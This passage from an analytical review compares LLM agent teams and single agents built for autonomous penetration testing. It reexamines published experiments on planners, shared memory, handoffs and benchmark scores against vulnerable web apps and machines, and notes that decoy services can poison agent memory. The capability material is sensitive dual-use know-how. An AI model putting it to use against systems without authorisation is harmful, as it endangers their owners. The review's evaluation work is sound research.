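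If the manager and the single agent wrote equally good lists, and the specialist attacked as skilfully as the single agent, the stopping rule would explain the entire 14-point gap, and the handoff from manager to specialist would not have lowered the success rate. The manager's 44 successes would be the cases in which the first claim was right, and the single agent's other 17 successes would come from claims further down its list.

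That is only a possibility, because the paper does not state which claim on the list led to each of the single agent's successes. The ranking is consistent with it, because the arrangement that tests the most claims came first and the one that tests the fewest came last. A cleaner experiment would let the manager work through its whole list, or stop the single agent after its first claim.

The arrangement also poorly represents the managers in actual penetration-testing systems. HPTSA's manager and AutoPentest's Planner can both change their plans after a specialist fails. David and Gervais tested a manager that cannot learn from failure, so a low score for that design is weak evidence about the performance of managers that can adapt.

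### Why three tries gain less than expected

The independent agents exchange no messages during a run, so their lead over the single agent comes from trying three times. If each try had a 50.8% chance of success and the tries were independent, at least one would succeed in 88% of runs (1 − 0.492³). The actual figure was 64.2%, so failures are correlated, meaning that when one agent fails on a target, the others are likely to fail too.

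Most of the correlation seems to come from the targets. Counting each target twice, with and without source code, gives 40 test cases, each with 15 runs across all arrangements and models. Every run succeeded in 11 cases and none did in another 11, so extra tries could not have changed the result in those 22. The other 18 cases had 54 runs per arrangement. The single agent succeeded in 28 of them (52%) and the independent agents in 44 (81%). Three independent tries, each with a 52% chance of success, would succeed at least once 89% of the time. In these 18 cases, then, the three agents came fairly close to failing independently, and extra tries helped a great deal.

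The central manager succeeded in 11 of the same 54 runs (20%). Its disadvantage was much greater in these contested cases than overall, as one would expect if having a single guess hurt its performance.

In some of the 11 hopeless cases, finding the flaw was easy. Agents given the source code of one compiled program correctly identified its memory error in all 15 runs but never produced a working attack. More agents of the same kind or better communication would not have helped, since every agent had already identified the error.

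The main limitation for studying handoffs is the size of the targets. Their source code runs from 15 to 44 lines, and each has one flaw on one service whose address the agents receive at the start. No agent has to find a password, remember it and use it later on another machine. The manager hands over little more than the name of a suspected flaw. The experiment therefore measures the effect of more tries and of different ways to choose among claims, but hardly tests whether information survives a handoff. In a separate pilot with 60 runs, David and Gervais used two programs of more than 10,000 lines, which gave the agents much more to read but still only one flaw to find.

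### Adding an evaluator and then a planner

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) started with one agent and added others. They chose 30 challenges from XBOW, a benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications with hidden flags, and solved all 30 by hand so they could judge where an agent went wrong.

In the simplest arrangement, an executor explores the application, forms a plan and attacks. The second arrangement adds an evaluator, which reads the executor's reason for each action before the action runs. If the reason is weak, the evaluator blocks the action and returns it with comments, at most three times per action. The third arrangement also adds a planner, which explores the application using a reconnaissance component and writes a plan for both the executor and the evaluator. All three arrangements ran on GPT-5, with three runs per challenge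 and a limit of 50 steps per run. For comparison, the researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, once per challenge with Claude Opus 4.5.

| Arrangement | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs | Solved in all three runs | Average steps | Average cost | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | 12 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | 14 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s |
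| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | 16 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s |
| Claude Code | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | – | 45.5 | $1.26 | 285 s |

With GPT-5, the extra agents made the system succeed more often on challenges it could already solve, but they did not increase the number it could solve, since every arrangement solved 19 at least once. The model mattered much more. With the older GPT-4.1, the executor alone solved only 9 challenges.

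The gain in reliability is modest, and Bouchari and colleagues report no significance test. In a rough calculation that treats all 90 runs as independent, the difference between 45 and 53 successes is about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Comparing the results challenge by challenge would be more sensitive. The rise from 12 to 14 to 16 challenges solved every time also favours the planner, though it comes from the same runs.

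The savings came from failed runs, which ended sooner when there was a plan. Successful runs took a similar number of steps in every arrangement. The executor alone tended to continue until it reached the limit, while the system with a planner usually stopped after around 40 steps, having concluded that the plan was wrong.

However, the full team took 2.75 times as long as the executor alone, because the planner and evaluator run on every challenge, however simple. The evaluator's calls add time but aren't included in the step count. A tester paying by the token would prefer the team, but might not if the deadline were tight.

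Claude Code's result is better than the first column suggests, because it solved 19 challenges with one run each, while the GPT-5 arrangements had three runs to reach 19. In an average pass through the 30 challenges, the executor solved 15 and the full team solved 17.7. Claude Code could start subagents but rarely did, so its result came mostly from a single agent. It also used a different model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of its design from the effect of its model.

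### Loops, wandering and diagnosis

Bouchari and colleagues suggest that in failing runs without a planner, the evaluator keeps rejecting an action as the executor revises it. This would be a small delegation loop, which the limit of three rejections per action stops from continuing indefinitely. As evidence, they report that unsolved runs averaged seven rejections on both medium and hard challenges, while solved runs averaged three on medium challenges and four on hard ones.

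But failed runs are also longer, so they have more actions to reject. Per step, the evaluator rejected 16% of actions in unsolved runs and 14% in solved runs on medium challenges, and 19% and 16% respectively on hard ones. On easy challenges, the rate was lower in failed runs. The counts of rejected actions are therefore weak evidence of loops. They are also weak evidence that a planner fixes them, since on hard challenges the gap between unsolved and solved runs was wider with the planner (14% against 9%) than without it. Only four of the 30 challenges were hard, so neither comparison on hard challenges is strong evidence.

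There is better evidence that an executor working alone can drift away from a flaw it has already found. In one run, the agent had established by its ninth step that it could open other customers' orders, the flaw it needed, but it spent six steps looking for unrelated pages before it used the discovery. In another run, an agent found a way past an input filter by step 31, abandoned it, and searched the site's image files for the flag until the steps ran out. Both discoveries were in the agent's own history, so no handoff had lost them. A plan that names the flaw gives the executor a reason to keep working on it. It also gives the evaluator, which otherwise judges each action without seeing the whole run, a goal to judge the actions against.

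The planner identified the right vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the executor and evaluator successfully exploited 19 of those 23. None of the systems recognised the vulnerability in the remaining seven challenges, so seven of the 11 failures occurred during diagnosis, before the planner had handed anything over.

Of the four challenges that the planner diagnosed correctly but the executor failed to solve, three must have been the cross-site scripting challenges, because the planner recognised all three and the executor failed on each. In cross-site scripting, an attacker makes a website run code in a visitor's browser. Bouchari and colleagues attribute these three failures to the lack of a browser in the test environment, so the handoff from planner to executor could have been the main problem in at most one challenge. A web application with one flaw needs only a short plan,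 so handoffs may not work as well on a network of many hosts.

### When a planner helps

A planner leads the worst arrangement in the David and Gervais experiment and the most reliable one in the experiment by Bouchari and colleagues. The results are compatible because the two planners do different jobs. The planner in the David and Gervais experiment decides which single claim the team will test, so a slightly wrong plan makes the run fail. The planner in the Bouchari experiment advises an executor that has up to 50 steps, sees how the target responds and can adjust its attack, so a slightly wrong plan wastes only some of those steps.

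The comparisons also differ in other ways. Bouchari and colleagues added the planner and a reconnaissance component together to a system that already had an evaluator. They did not test a planner and executor without an evaluator, so the planner's own contribution is uncertain. Half of the targets in the David and Gervais study were compiled programs, on which every arrangement performed poorly, while Bouchari and colleagues used only web applications.

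Neither planner could succeed in a run without a diagnosis. A manager that receives no further evidence after its first decision also cannot correct that decision if it is wrong.

If this explanation is right, a planner that revises its choice after every action should do better still. CheckMate, the system in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025), has such a planner. A conventional planning program picks the next action, a language-model agent carries it out, and a language model interprets the result and updates the planner. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) reports that CheckMate improved success by more than 20% and cut cost by more than 50% with the base model unchanged. This result supports planning that responds to evidence, but it is less informative about teams of language-model agents, because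 CheckMate's planner is an ordinary program and its designers also supplied a set of predefined attack actions.

### Comparisons of complete systems

More recent studies have compared published systems with each other or with simple baselines. They use newer models and more targets than the two controlled experiments, but the systems they compare differ in more than how their agents are arranged.

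In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the handoff from reconnaissance to exploitation. If a system failed to identify a vulnerability, they gave it the correct answer before exploitation began. They ran five systems with Gemini 3 Pro on 50 web vulnerabilities. Hexstrike-AI, a multi-agent system, identified 27 of the vulnerabilities by itself and exploited 33 once it had the correct answer for all 50. CyberStrikeAI, a monolithic system, identified 29 and exploited 29.

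Yu and colleagues credit Hexstrike-AI's advantage in exploitation to its agents keeping separate state. Two other multi-agent systems in the same test exploited only 29 and 24, so having several agents was not enough to produce that advantage. The systems also came with different tools, which could explain the whole difference. Peng and colleagues' comparison of thirteen frameworks has the same problem. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) has another, because its team runs autonomously while a human operator types in the commands for its single agent.

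Even with the correct diagnosis injected, the best system failed on 17 of the 50 vulnerabilities. When its agents also received verified examples of attacks, it succeeded on 45. For these targets, a handoff that carried only the diagnosis would often have left the exploitation agent without enough information to succeed.

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 twice on all 104 XBOW challenges to test how much a plain coding agent can do without security-specific design. It solved 70 challenges in each pass and 81 in at least one of the two. MAPTA, a system with a coordinator, a sandbox agent and a validator, had reportedly solved 80 with the same model. In a single pass, MAPTA beat the plain agent by about 10 percentage points, but the plain agent closed the gap with a second pass.

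Two passes of Codex cost about $55, compared with about $21 for MAPTA's single pass. In David and Gervais's experiment, by contrast, the single agent was much the cheapest. However, Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun MAPTA, and they had to repair about 40 of the challenges before using them, so the two scores come from slightly different tests.

The repeated passes show the same kind of correlation as the three independent agents. Two independent passes at 67.3% would together solve 89% of the challenges, but Codex solved only 78% across both. Chance still played a large part, since Codex solved 22 challenges in one pass but not the other. Researchers who run each system only once can easily mistake such variation for an effect of the design.

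Dhakal and colleagues also gave Codex two versions of instructions written for security testing. Without them, Codex scored 70 in both passes. It scored 64 and 58 with one version and 60 and 68 with the other, and the cost rose. Designers often justify specialist agents on the grounds that each can hold expert instructions. These results suggest that such instructions do not help by themselves, at least for a model that already has knowledge of the subject.

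Codex with GPT-5 solved 72% of the XBOW cross-site scripting challenges without a dedicated browser tool. This casts doubt on Bouchari and colleagues' explanation that their system failed challenges of this type because it lacked a browser, although the missing browser may have made these attacks harder for the executor.

The limit of 19 out of 30 no longer holds. Codex with GPT-5.5, still a plain coding agent, solved 96 of the 104 XBOW challenges in each of two passes, and solved 99 of them at least once. A team could therefore improve on only eight challenges per pass, too few to distinguish a good arrangement from a mediocre one. An experiment with current models would need harder targets, preferably ones where agents have to carry findings from one machine to the next.

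## Experiments that add shared memory, messaging or replanning

An experiment that compares a team with a single agent changes many things at once. A narrower experiment keeps the team and changes only how information moves within it, for example by adding a shared list of credentials. If lost information causes failures, the team should complete more of the test after the change.

The gain from a repair also depends on how often lost information causes failures and how often the agents succeed once they have that information. Suppose a team fails on a share F of its subtasks, and lost information causes a share q of those failures. If the repair delivers the missing information in a share r of these cases, and the agents then succeed with probability s, the success rate should rise by F × q × r × s. If the team fails on 60% of subtasks and lost information causes a quarter of the failures,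 a perfect repair adds at most 15 percentage points. If the repair delivers the information 80% of the time and the agents then succeed half the time, the gain is 6 points. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the best system still failed on 17 of 50 vulnerabilities after receiving the correct diagnosis, so s can be well below 1.

A small gain can mean that the team rarely lost information, that the repair didn't work, or that the agents couldn't use the information they received.

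### Five additions to three systems

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, made the most direct attempt to fix coordination failures in penetration testing. They tested three modular systems built on GPT-4 (AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal) and three models working alone (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The targets were 14 deliberately vulnerable machines and challenges, mostly from Hack The Box, with 204 subtasks in total. The main measure was the share of subtasks completed.

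The researchers also looked for root causes, and attributed 68% of looping and repetition failures to prompts without an explicit stop condition, 22% to a lack of shared state between agents, and 10% to a tendency to repeat steps that seem safe. By this count, a clear stopping rule would prevent about three times as many loops as sharing state between agents. These percentages may not apply widely, because AutoAttacker was the only one of the six systems that the researchers recorded as stuck in a loop.

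Huang and colleagues then proposed five additions. The table gives the reported gains in percentage points.

| Addition | What it does | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Global context memory | Keeps the results of earlier tasks available in later phases | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Inter-agent messaging | Passes one module's output to another in a structured form | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
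| Context-conditioned invocation | Blocks redundant or unsuitable tool calls | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | Revises and reorders the plan after a partial failure | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Real-time monitoring | Watches the network and lets the agent react to changes | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Sum | | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At face value, structured messaging adds 11.8 to 16.2 points, more than memory does in any of the three systems. Adaptive planning adds even more in two of them.

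### Gains that sum to exactly 100%

For each of the three systems, the baseline and the five gains sum to exactly 100%, which would hardly ever happen if the gains were measured separately. Memory and messaging partly repair the same fault, so a subtask that needs a forgotten password could succeed with either addition and count towards both gains. A subtask that needs both repairs would count towards neither. Even if each sum could only fall within a ten-point range around 100%, with every value to one decimal place equally likely, all three would equal 100.0% only about once in a million times.

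The appendices do not make clear how the researchers obtained the gains. One lists every combination as a variant with its own completion rate, such as 41.5% for AutoAttacker with messaging, which suggests 15 separate measurements. But each rate equals the baseline plus the gain, and Huang and colleagues give no procedure or number of runs for the variants. According to another appendix, no model used external memory during the evaluation, apart from a retrieval feature built into PenHeal, though this may refer only to the baseline runs.

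The figures would make more sense as shares of the remaining failures. The researchers could have assigned each failed subtask to the capability that seemed to be missing, then reported each capability's share as the gain from adding it. Such shares have to sum to 100%. The paper's table also lists a maximum of 100% for every system, which fits this explanation.

If the gains are shares of failures, poor communication between modules would account for 21% of AutoAttacker's failures, 28% of PentestGPT's and 25% of PenHeal's. These figures would estimate q, the share of failures that involve lost information. They would not be evidence that messages reach the right agent or that the agent succeeds after reading them.

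If the gains are real measurements, they fit poorly with the root causes that Huang and colleagues report. They list missing shared state only as a cause of looping, and it accounts for 22% of looping cases. They never recorded PentestGPT or PenHeal as stuck in a loop, yet messaging would have had to fix more than 22% of all failures in those systems. Messaging can help with failures that have a different main cause, but such a large effect would be surprising.

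The baselines are uncertain too. For the three models working alone, the overall completion rate is the plain average of the rates in seven task categories, which is 72.7% for GPT-4. Calculated the same way, the rates are 46.3% for AutoAttacker, 68.6% for PentestGPT and 73.3% for PenHeal, which are 20 to 27 points higher than the overall rates listed for them in the table. PenHeal would then do as well as GPT-4 alone, whereas in the table it is 20 points behind.

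The reported 11.8 to 16.2 points are therefore best treated as a rough estimate of how many failures involve poor communication. Measuring the effect of messaging would take repeated runs with and without it.

### Removing the channel between phases

In *VulnBot*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed one component at a time from a complete system. They used the open model Llama 3.1-405B on the 11 real-world tasks of AutoPenBench, a benchmark that divides each task into subtasks.

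The full system completed 55 subtasks, compared with 37 without the task graph, 32 without specialised roles and 27 without the Summarizer, which carries results from one phase to the next. The full system also completed three whole tasks, while the reduced versions completed none.

Without VulnBot, the Llama model completed 29 subtasks on the same tasks. A team that could not pass information between its phases did about as well, which would be expected if the benefit of dividing the work depends on the handoff.

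This is good evidence that phases need some channel, but it shows little about how good the channel has to be. Disabling the Summarizer cuts off communication between phases, which no designer would choose to do. The reduced version also lost the Summarizer's record of which command session is open on the target. Comparing the full system with a version that passed on the last part of the raw log would show whether summarising itself helps.

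Removing the three components one at a time reduced the number of completed subtasks by 18, 23 and 28. Those losses sum to 69, more than the 55 subtasks that the full system completed, so some subtasks must depend on more than one component. For instance, a task graph for exploitation is of little use to a planner that lacks information about which services are running. Such overlap is normal in a working system, which makes the neat sums in the table from Huang and colleagues even more suspect.

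The handoff in D-CIPHER (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a system for capture-the-flag challenges, would suit a more precise test. Its Planner delegates one task at a time to an Executor that starts with an empty history. When the Executor finishes, the Planner sees only a free-text summary of its work, or a warning if the Executor wrote none. The agents also share one Linux environment, so a file that one Executor creates is still there for the next, even if the summary doesn't mention it.

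In a component test, Udeshi and colleagues removed the Planner and gave the whole challenge to a single Executor. This also removed the handoff, so the test can't separate the handoff's effect from the Planner's. To isolate the handoff, researchers would have to keep both agents and change what the summary contains.

### Memory in a single agent

Agents lose information even when they work alone. In an exploratory study of Llama models without VulnBot, Kong and colleagues attributed 86 of 203 failures (42%) to loss of context. This category was broad and, during reconnaissance, included misunderstanding the user's initial description. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues attributed 18% of the failures they coded to context forgetting.

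They built PentestGPT v2, a single agent with three main additions. A tool layer gives it documented interfaces to 38 security tools. A difficulty assessment guides its search for a way in, and a memory keeps facts outside the context window. The difficulty of a line of attack is

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

where all the quantities run from 0 to 1. H is the estimated number of steps remaining, relative to other lines of attack. E is confidence in the evidence so far, C is the fraction of the context window in use, and S is the success rate of earlier attempts on the same line. Above 0.6 the agent gathers more information, and below 0.3 it attacks. Between these values the language model decides. The agent abandons a line of attack whose difficulty is above 0.8 after more than three attempts.

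Deng and colleagues tested the additions with GPT-5.2 on the XBOW web challenges, 13 single machines and GOAD, a simulated company network of five Windows hosts.

| Version | XBOW challenges solved | Machines fully compromised (of 13) | GOAD hosts compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + difficulty assessment | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

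Better tools produced the largest gain on XBOW but made no difference on GOAD, where an attack has to continue from host to host. Difficulty assessment and memory each added one host on GOAD. The gain from memory fits the theory well, since attacks there reuse credentials found earlier. But it is only one host, and the gain of one machine on the other benchmark is no larger than the variation between trials that Deng and colleagues report.

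The eight-point gain on XBOW is larger but harder to explain. These challenges typically take one to three steps, so the agent has little history to lose. Memory may have helped in another way, such as by keeping irrelevant output out of the prompt. The basic agent is also easy to improve on, since it keeps only a sliding window of recent history.

The order of the additions also matters. Deng and colleagues describe disabling components, but their table adds them one after another, so it shows what memory contributes to an agent that already has the other two. Memory might help less in a basic agent that cannot use its tools properly, or more in one that lacks a good search method. PentestGPT v2 has no handoffs between agents, so none of its gain comes from fixing them.

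### Memory and review in a team

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MazeRunner*, tested similar additions in a team of agents. A manager called the Strategist chooses tasks and an Executor carries them out. When something fails, a Reviewer decides whether the whole approach was wrong, the Executor made a local mistake or a prerequisite was missing, and the Strategist revises the plan. A database outside the agents' context windows stores the tasks and the clues found so far.

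MazeRunner completed 47.7% of subtasks on 10 Hack The Box machines released in 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 20 million tokens per machine. With the same model, PentestGPT v2 completed 36.2% and Claude Code 34.2%. These systems differ in many ways, so the component tests are more informative about the effects of memory and review.

Li and colleagues ran those tests with GPT-5.2 on five machines. The full system completed 73.5% of subtasks. Without the database, it completed 58.8% and its overhead rose by about 27%. Without the Reviewer, it completed 51.5% and its token use rose by more than 80% to 79.5 million. The percentages match 50, 40 and 35 of 68 subtasks, so the system completed about 10 fewer subtasks without the database and about 15 fewer without the Reviewer.

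The true differences are probably smaller than those reported, because Li and colleagues chose machines on which the full system had already gained at least an ordinary user's access. This choice favours the full system, since it can include machines where that system succeeded by luck and excludes any where only a reduced version would have succeeded. They also report no repeated runs for these variants.

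The result for the Reviewer is more convincing because a larger token budget cannot explain the gain. The Reviewer adds calls of its own, but the team uses far fewer tokens overall because the Executor wastes less work on dead ends. The Executor accounts for 75% to 95% of all tokens, so a modest amount of review can save more tokens than it uses.

Li and colleagues also classified the runs that failed to gain full control of a machine. MazeRunner had forgotten a clue in 1 of 17 such runs, Claude Code in 5 of 20 and PentestGPT v2 in 4 of 19. These numbers are small, but PentestGPT v2 forgot clues despite having a memory designed to prevent this. The two groups may have run different versions of PentestGPT v2, since Li and colleagues describe it as a derivative of Claude Code that starts subagents, whereas Deng and colleagues call it a single-agent system.

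### Extra calls and extra instructions

Along with information, an added component such as messaging or review usually brings extra model calls, new instructions and another chance to notice a mistake, any of which could raise the success rate. David and Gervais's three independent agents exchanged no messages but still outperformed a single agent because they had more tries.

Huang and colleagues found that 68% of loops come from prompts without a stop condition, so one sentence about when to stop could by itself provide part of the benefit of adaptive planning. Human operators also stepped in during their experiment, as often as 11 times in a single task category with PentestGPT. Unless the operators helped equally often with and without an added feature, their help could account for some of the difference in results.

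Researchers can separate the effect of the information in messages from the effect of the extra model calls by running a control team. Its agents would write and read messages as usual, but a program would replace each message with an equally long, neutral restatement of the task. If teams with real messages succeeded more often, the contents must have mattered. Huang et al., Kong et al., Deng et al. and Li et al. do not report such a control.

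Removing a component creates a different problem, because designers write a system's prompts and programs assuming that all its parts are present. A planner whose instructions refer to a summary may behave oddly when no summary arrives, and the resulting failures would make the information in the summary seem more valuable than it is.

Comparison with a control team would still show only an average effect. To find out whether a repaired handoff caused that effect, researchers could place the password for one machine on another and trace it through the logs. They would check whether the agent that found the password recorded it, and whether the later specialist received it and used it correctly. This would measure r and s directly and show whether shared memory had raised the success rate for some unrelated reason.

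### Text, records and graphs

None of these tests changes a handoff's format while keeping its contents the same, so they cannot show which format works best. However, the designs suggest where each format is likely to fail.

A free-text summary can preserve an explanation that the system's designers didn't anticipate, such as why a login failed, but it can also omit a detail that matters later.

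PentestGPT v2 keeps a structured record of hosts, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities, with the time and step at which the agent discovered each one. This record preserves exact values, such as passwords, however long the test lasts, but it may lose observations that don't fit any of its fields.

One of MazeRunner's graphs shows which tasks depend on which, and another links each clue to the task that produced it and to tasks that might use it. In the invented laboratory test, such a link could show the exploitation specialist the database password when it is needed for the login task. If that task doesn't exist yet when the reconnaissance specialist finds the password, an agent has to add the link later.

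How the graph is maintained also matters. The original PentestGPT kept its task tree as text, which the model could corrupt. In PentestGPT v2, a program updates the tree outside the model's context.

Having agents read the whole record before every action can make them less accurate. Deng and colleagues tested three older models on instructions from penetration tests and found that accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. PentestGPT v2 therefore shows the model mainly facts about the current target, with short summaries of other lines of attack. This selection can also leave out information the model needs. If the agent files the database password under the web server where the password was found, the model may not see it when working on the database server. PentestGPT v2 reduces this risk by passing newly discovered credentials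 to other lines of attack that might need them.

Information can expire in any format, and prose summaries such as VulnBot's don't show the planner how old a claim is. A timestamp helps, but age doesn't reliably show whether a claim is still valid, since an hour-old password may still work after a five-minute-old session has closed.

A graph can also preserve an outdated conclusion. VulnBot keeps completed tasks when it revises its plan, so a port scan stays marked complete even after a new login exposes services that the scan could not reach. The scan is repeated only if the planner orders another one. In a related case, PentestGPT v2 automatically reconsiders abandoned lines of attack when a new credential might make them possible.

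When agents pass findings along in a chain of summaries, an error passes from one agent to the next, and the evidence that could expose it may be lost on the way, whereas an error in a shared record reaches every agent that looks up the entry. Deng and colleagues warn that defenders can exploit this by running services that only look vulnerable, which fill the agent's memory with false information.

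PentestGPT v2 scores evidence to separate guesses from tested facts. A flaw the agent infers from a version number scores 0.5, and a login that works scores 1.0. This helps with the agent's own mistakes but protects less against deception, since a login to a trap that accepts a stolen password would also score 1.0.

In a graph, one error can affect tasks that no agent has examined. When MazeRunner marks a task as permanently failed, a program blocks every task that depends on it. If a database login failed only because of a network timeout, the program would block all the work that depended on that login. Li and colleagues acknowledge that timeouts and ambiguous output can still cause such wrong decisions. But a correction can spread just as efficiently, because changing one entry could restore all the blocked tasks, whereas an error in a chain of summaries may need correcting in several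 places.

Several agents writing to shared state at the same time can also make conflicting entries. MazeRunner avoids this by running only one task at a time, but the team then loses parallel work, one of the main advantages it could have over a single agent.

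## Log reviews of thirteen frameworks on the same challenges

Peng and colleagues ran 13 published frameworks under the same conditions, and a team of reviewers read the logs by hand. The reviewers found lost information, duplicated work and misrouted subtasks. Their review came closer to finding where agents lose a fact than the experiments with memory or messaging, none of which followed a fact through the logs. Every system also received a score, which gives a rough idea of how well systems with these faults perform.

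### One model, 22 challenges, 660 logs

The frameworks were all open source, differed in design and could carry out a whole test. Many came from code repositories and competitions and had no paper describing them. For comparison, Peng and colleagues added two ordinary coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, each with a short prompt and terminal access. Every system used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 as its backbone model.

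The targets were 22 XBOW web challenges, of which nine were easy, nine medium and four hard. Each system attempted each challenge twice, each time with an empty history and a fresh copy of the target. A success earned 2, 3 or 5 points depending on difficulty, so the maximum score was 130. The 15 systems produced 660 logs. More than 15 cybersecurity students and researchers spent over four months reading more than 1,500 logs, which included these and the logs of follow-up experiments.

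| System | Arrangement | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Explorer and parallel workers | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | Planners, executor and reviewer with shared graphs | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | One agent, with a subagent it never called | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Manager and three specialists | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
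| Kimi CLI (baseline) | One agent | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| Claude Code (baseline) | One agent | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | One agent | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | One agent, with a summariser that never ran | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |
| newmapta | Manager and three specialists | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | One worker and several supervisors | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | Decision, reflection and communication agents | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 |
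| CHYing | Manager, adviser and two executors | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent-autopt | Planner and executor | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| VulnBot | Three fixed phases | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT | Modules around a task tree | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The PentestGPT in this table is a community version that runs without a human operator.

With only two runs per challenge, chance can affect the scores considerably. If a system solves a challenge with probability p, the probability that two independent runs disagree is 2p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the number of successes. Dhakal and colleagues ran the same agent twice on 104 challenges and got different results on 22 of them. At that rate, about five of the 22 challenges in this comparison would have different results between runs. The standard deviation would then be a little over two successes, or about six points, for a system's score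 and about nine points for the difference between two systems. The order of the top four is therefore uncertain, but the 61-point gap between CTFSOLVER and VulnBot is far larger than chance would produce.

Peng and colleagues also kept each framework's default limit on the number of rounds, so the systems had unequal budgets. A high score in their comparison can therefore reflect more attempts as well as better coordination. David and Gervais instead gave every arrangement the same budget per run.

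### Findings that later steps never used

When CHYing's history grows too long, its program keeps only the ten most recent messages, so an account or hidden page found during reconnaissance is among the first things lost. The reviewers saw CHYing repeat earlier attempts on complex challenges and attributed the repetition to this limit. However, the appendix on CHYing describes a different rule, which limits only tool output and keeps the first ten results. Under that rule, the agents would lose their latest findings instead of their earliest.

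CHYing also has a tool for recording successful findings, but its developers never connected it to any of the agents, so none of them could use it.

H-Pentest summarises its history once it exceeds 6,400 tokens, which is very early given that the tool descriptions alone take up about 7,000 tokens in SickHackShark. The reviewers concluded that H-Pentest compresses clues before any agent has tested them, when nothing yet marks them as important. A second routine runs at 96,000 tokens and ranks messages before summarising them. It adds points for words such as "success" and deducts them for "error" and "failure". This could push failed attempts out of the summary, although an agent needs to know about them to avoid repeating them.

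Cruiser loses information because its communication agent checks for important findings only every sixth round, when it copies anything important in the current message to a shared file. If discoveries are equally likely in every round and each appears in only one message, about one in six reaches the file. The actual share may be higher, since agents often mention a finding again later.

Tinyctfer is a single agent, so it has no handoffs between agents, but it rarely reads its own notes. It is instructed to write a note as soon as it finds credentials or confirms a flaw, and it often does. The reviewers found only two logs in which it read its notes. In one, it was writing its final summary. In the other, the note led it to repeatedly try the wrong type of flaw.

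An agent that doesn't read its notes may still have the same facts in its context. Tinyctfer succeeded in 27 of its 44 runs, almost always without consulting its notes. It more clearly lost information in challenge 004, where it recorded a failed attempt only as blocked. The Claude Code baseline kept the server's full reply, which showed what the server had rejected and gave the model a better basis for its next attempt.

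Peng and colleagues' analysis of challenge 026 allows a rough estimate of how often one of these losses occurred, although they don't count each type. The target ran an outdated web server with a publicly known flaw. In 5 of the 30 runs, the agents obtained the server's version number, failed to connect it with the flaw and pursued other attacks. Four of these runs came from teams and one from the Claude Code baseline, so the failure can occur without a handoff. In another 17 runs, the system identified the flaw but could not exploit it, so better use of the version number could have helped in at most 5 of the 22 failed runs.

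### Repeated tasks and idle specialists

In sub-agent-autopt, a planner assigns one task at a time to an executor, which has up to 15 rounds to complete it. If the executor fails, it returns too little information for the planner to work out what went wrong, so the planner issues nearly the same task again. The planner receives only the last three steps and the five most recent findings, which leaves little room for details of the failure. The framework removes recently completed tasks from each new plan to avoid loops, but this did not prevent the repetition. Sub-agent-autopt also needed far more model calls per solved easy or medium challenge than any other framework.

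The manager in newmapta has a tool that could help with this problem. If a specialist's report is unsatisfactory, the manager can ask a question and send the specialist back to work. newmapta scored 54 and sub-agent-autopt scored 32, but the two frameworks differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the manager's questions.

CHYing is an example of subtask misrouting. One of its executors writes Python scripts, and the other runs established security tools. The scripting executor is the default, and the manager rarely calls the other one, so most tests run without those tools.

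It is less clear how much rarely calling the executor lowers CHYing's score. When Peng and colleagues gave CyberStrikeAI 115 tools instead of 30, its score rose only from 55 to 58, a difference well within chance variation. The plain coding agents also did well with mostly general tools. If the same holds for CHYing, calling the executor more often would not raise its score much.

CHYing's manager also discards alternatives. Its adviser usually proposes two plans, and the manager often takes the one with the higher confidence, so in practice the system follows one path although it is meant to explore several. The central manager in the David and Gervais experiment was more restricted, since it could test only one claim per run.

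In H-Pentest, by contrast, the worker gets too much advice from three supervisors. One reviews the overall course of the test, another adjusts the strategy and a third refines the attacks. Their suggestions reach the worker at the same stage and sometimes conflict, or the worker follows one supervisor and neglects the others. Giving one supervisor the final say would remove the conflict, but the worker could then receive consistently bad advice.

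After each action, Cruiser's reflection agent suggests the next four steps. The decision agent usually carries out only the first, then receives four new suggestions. After 20 actions, the history would contain 80 suggested steps, about 60 of which the agent never took. The reviewers found that these near-identical plans crowded the context and made the advice less useful.

### Gaps that begin in reconnaissance

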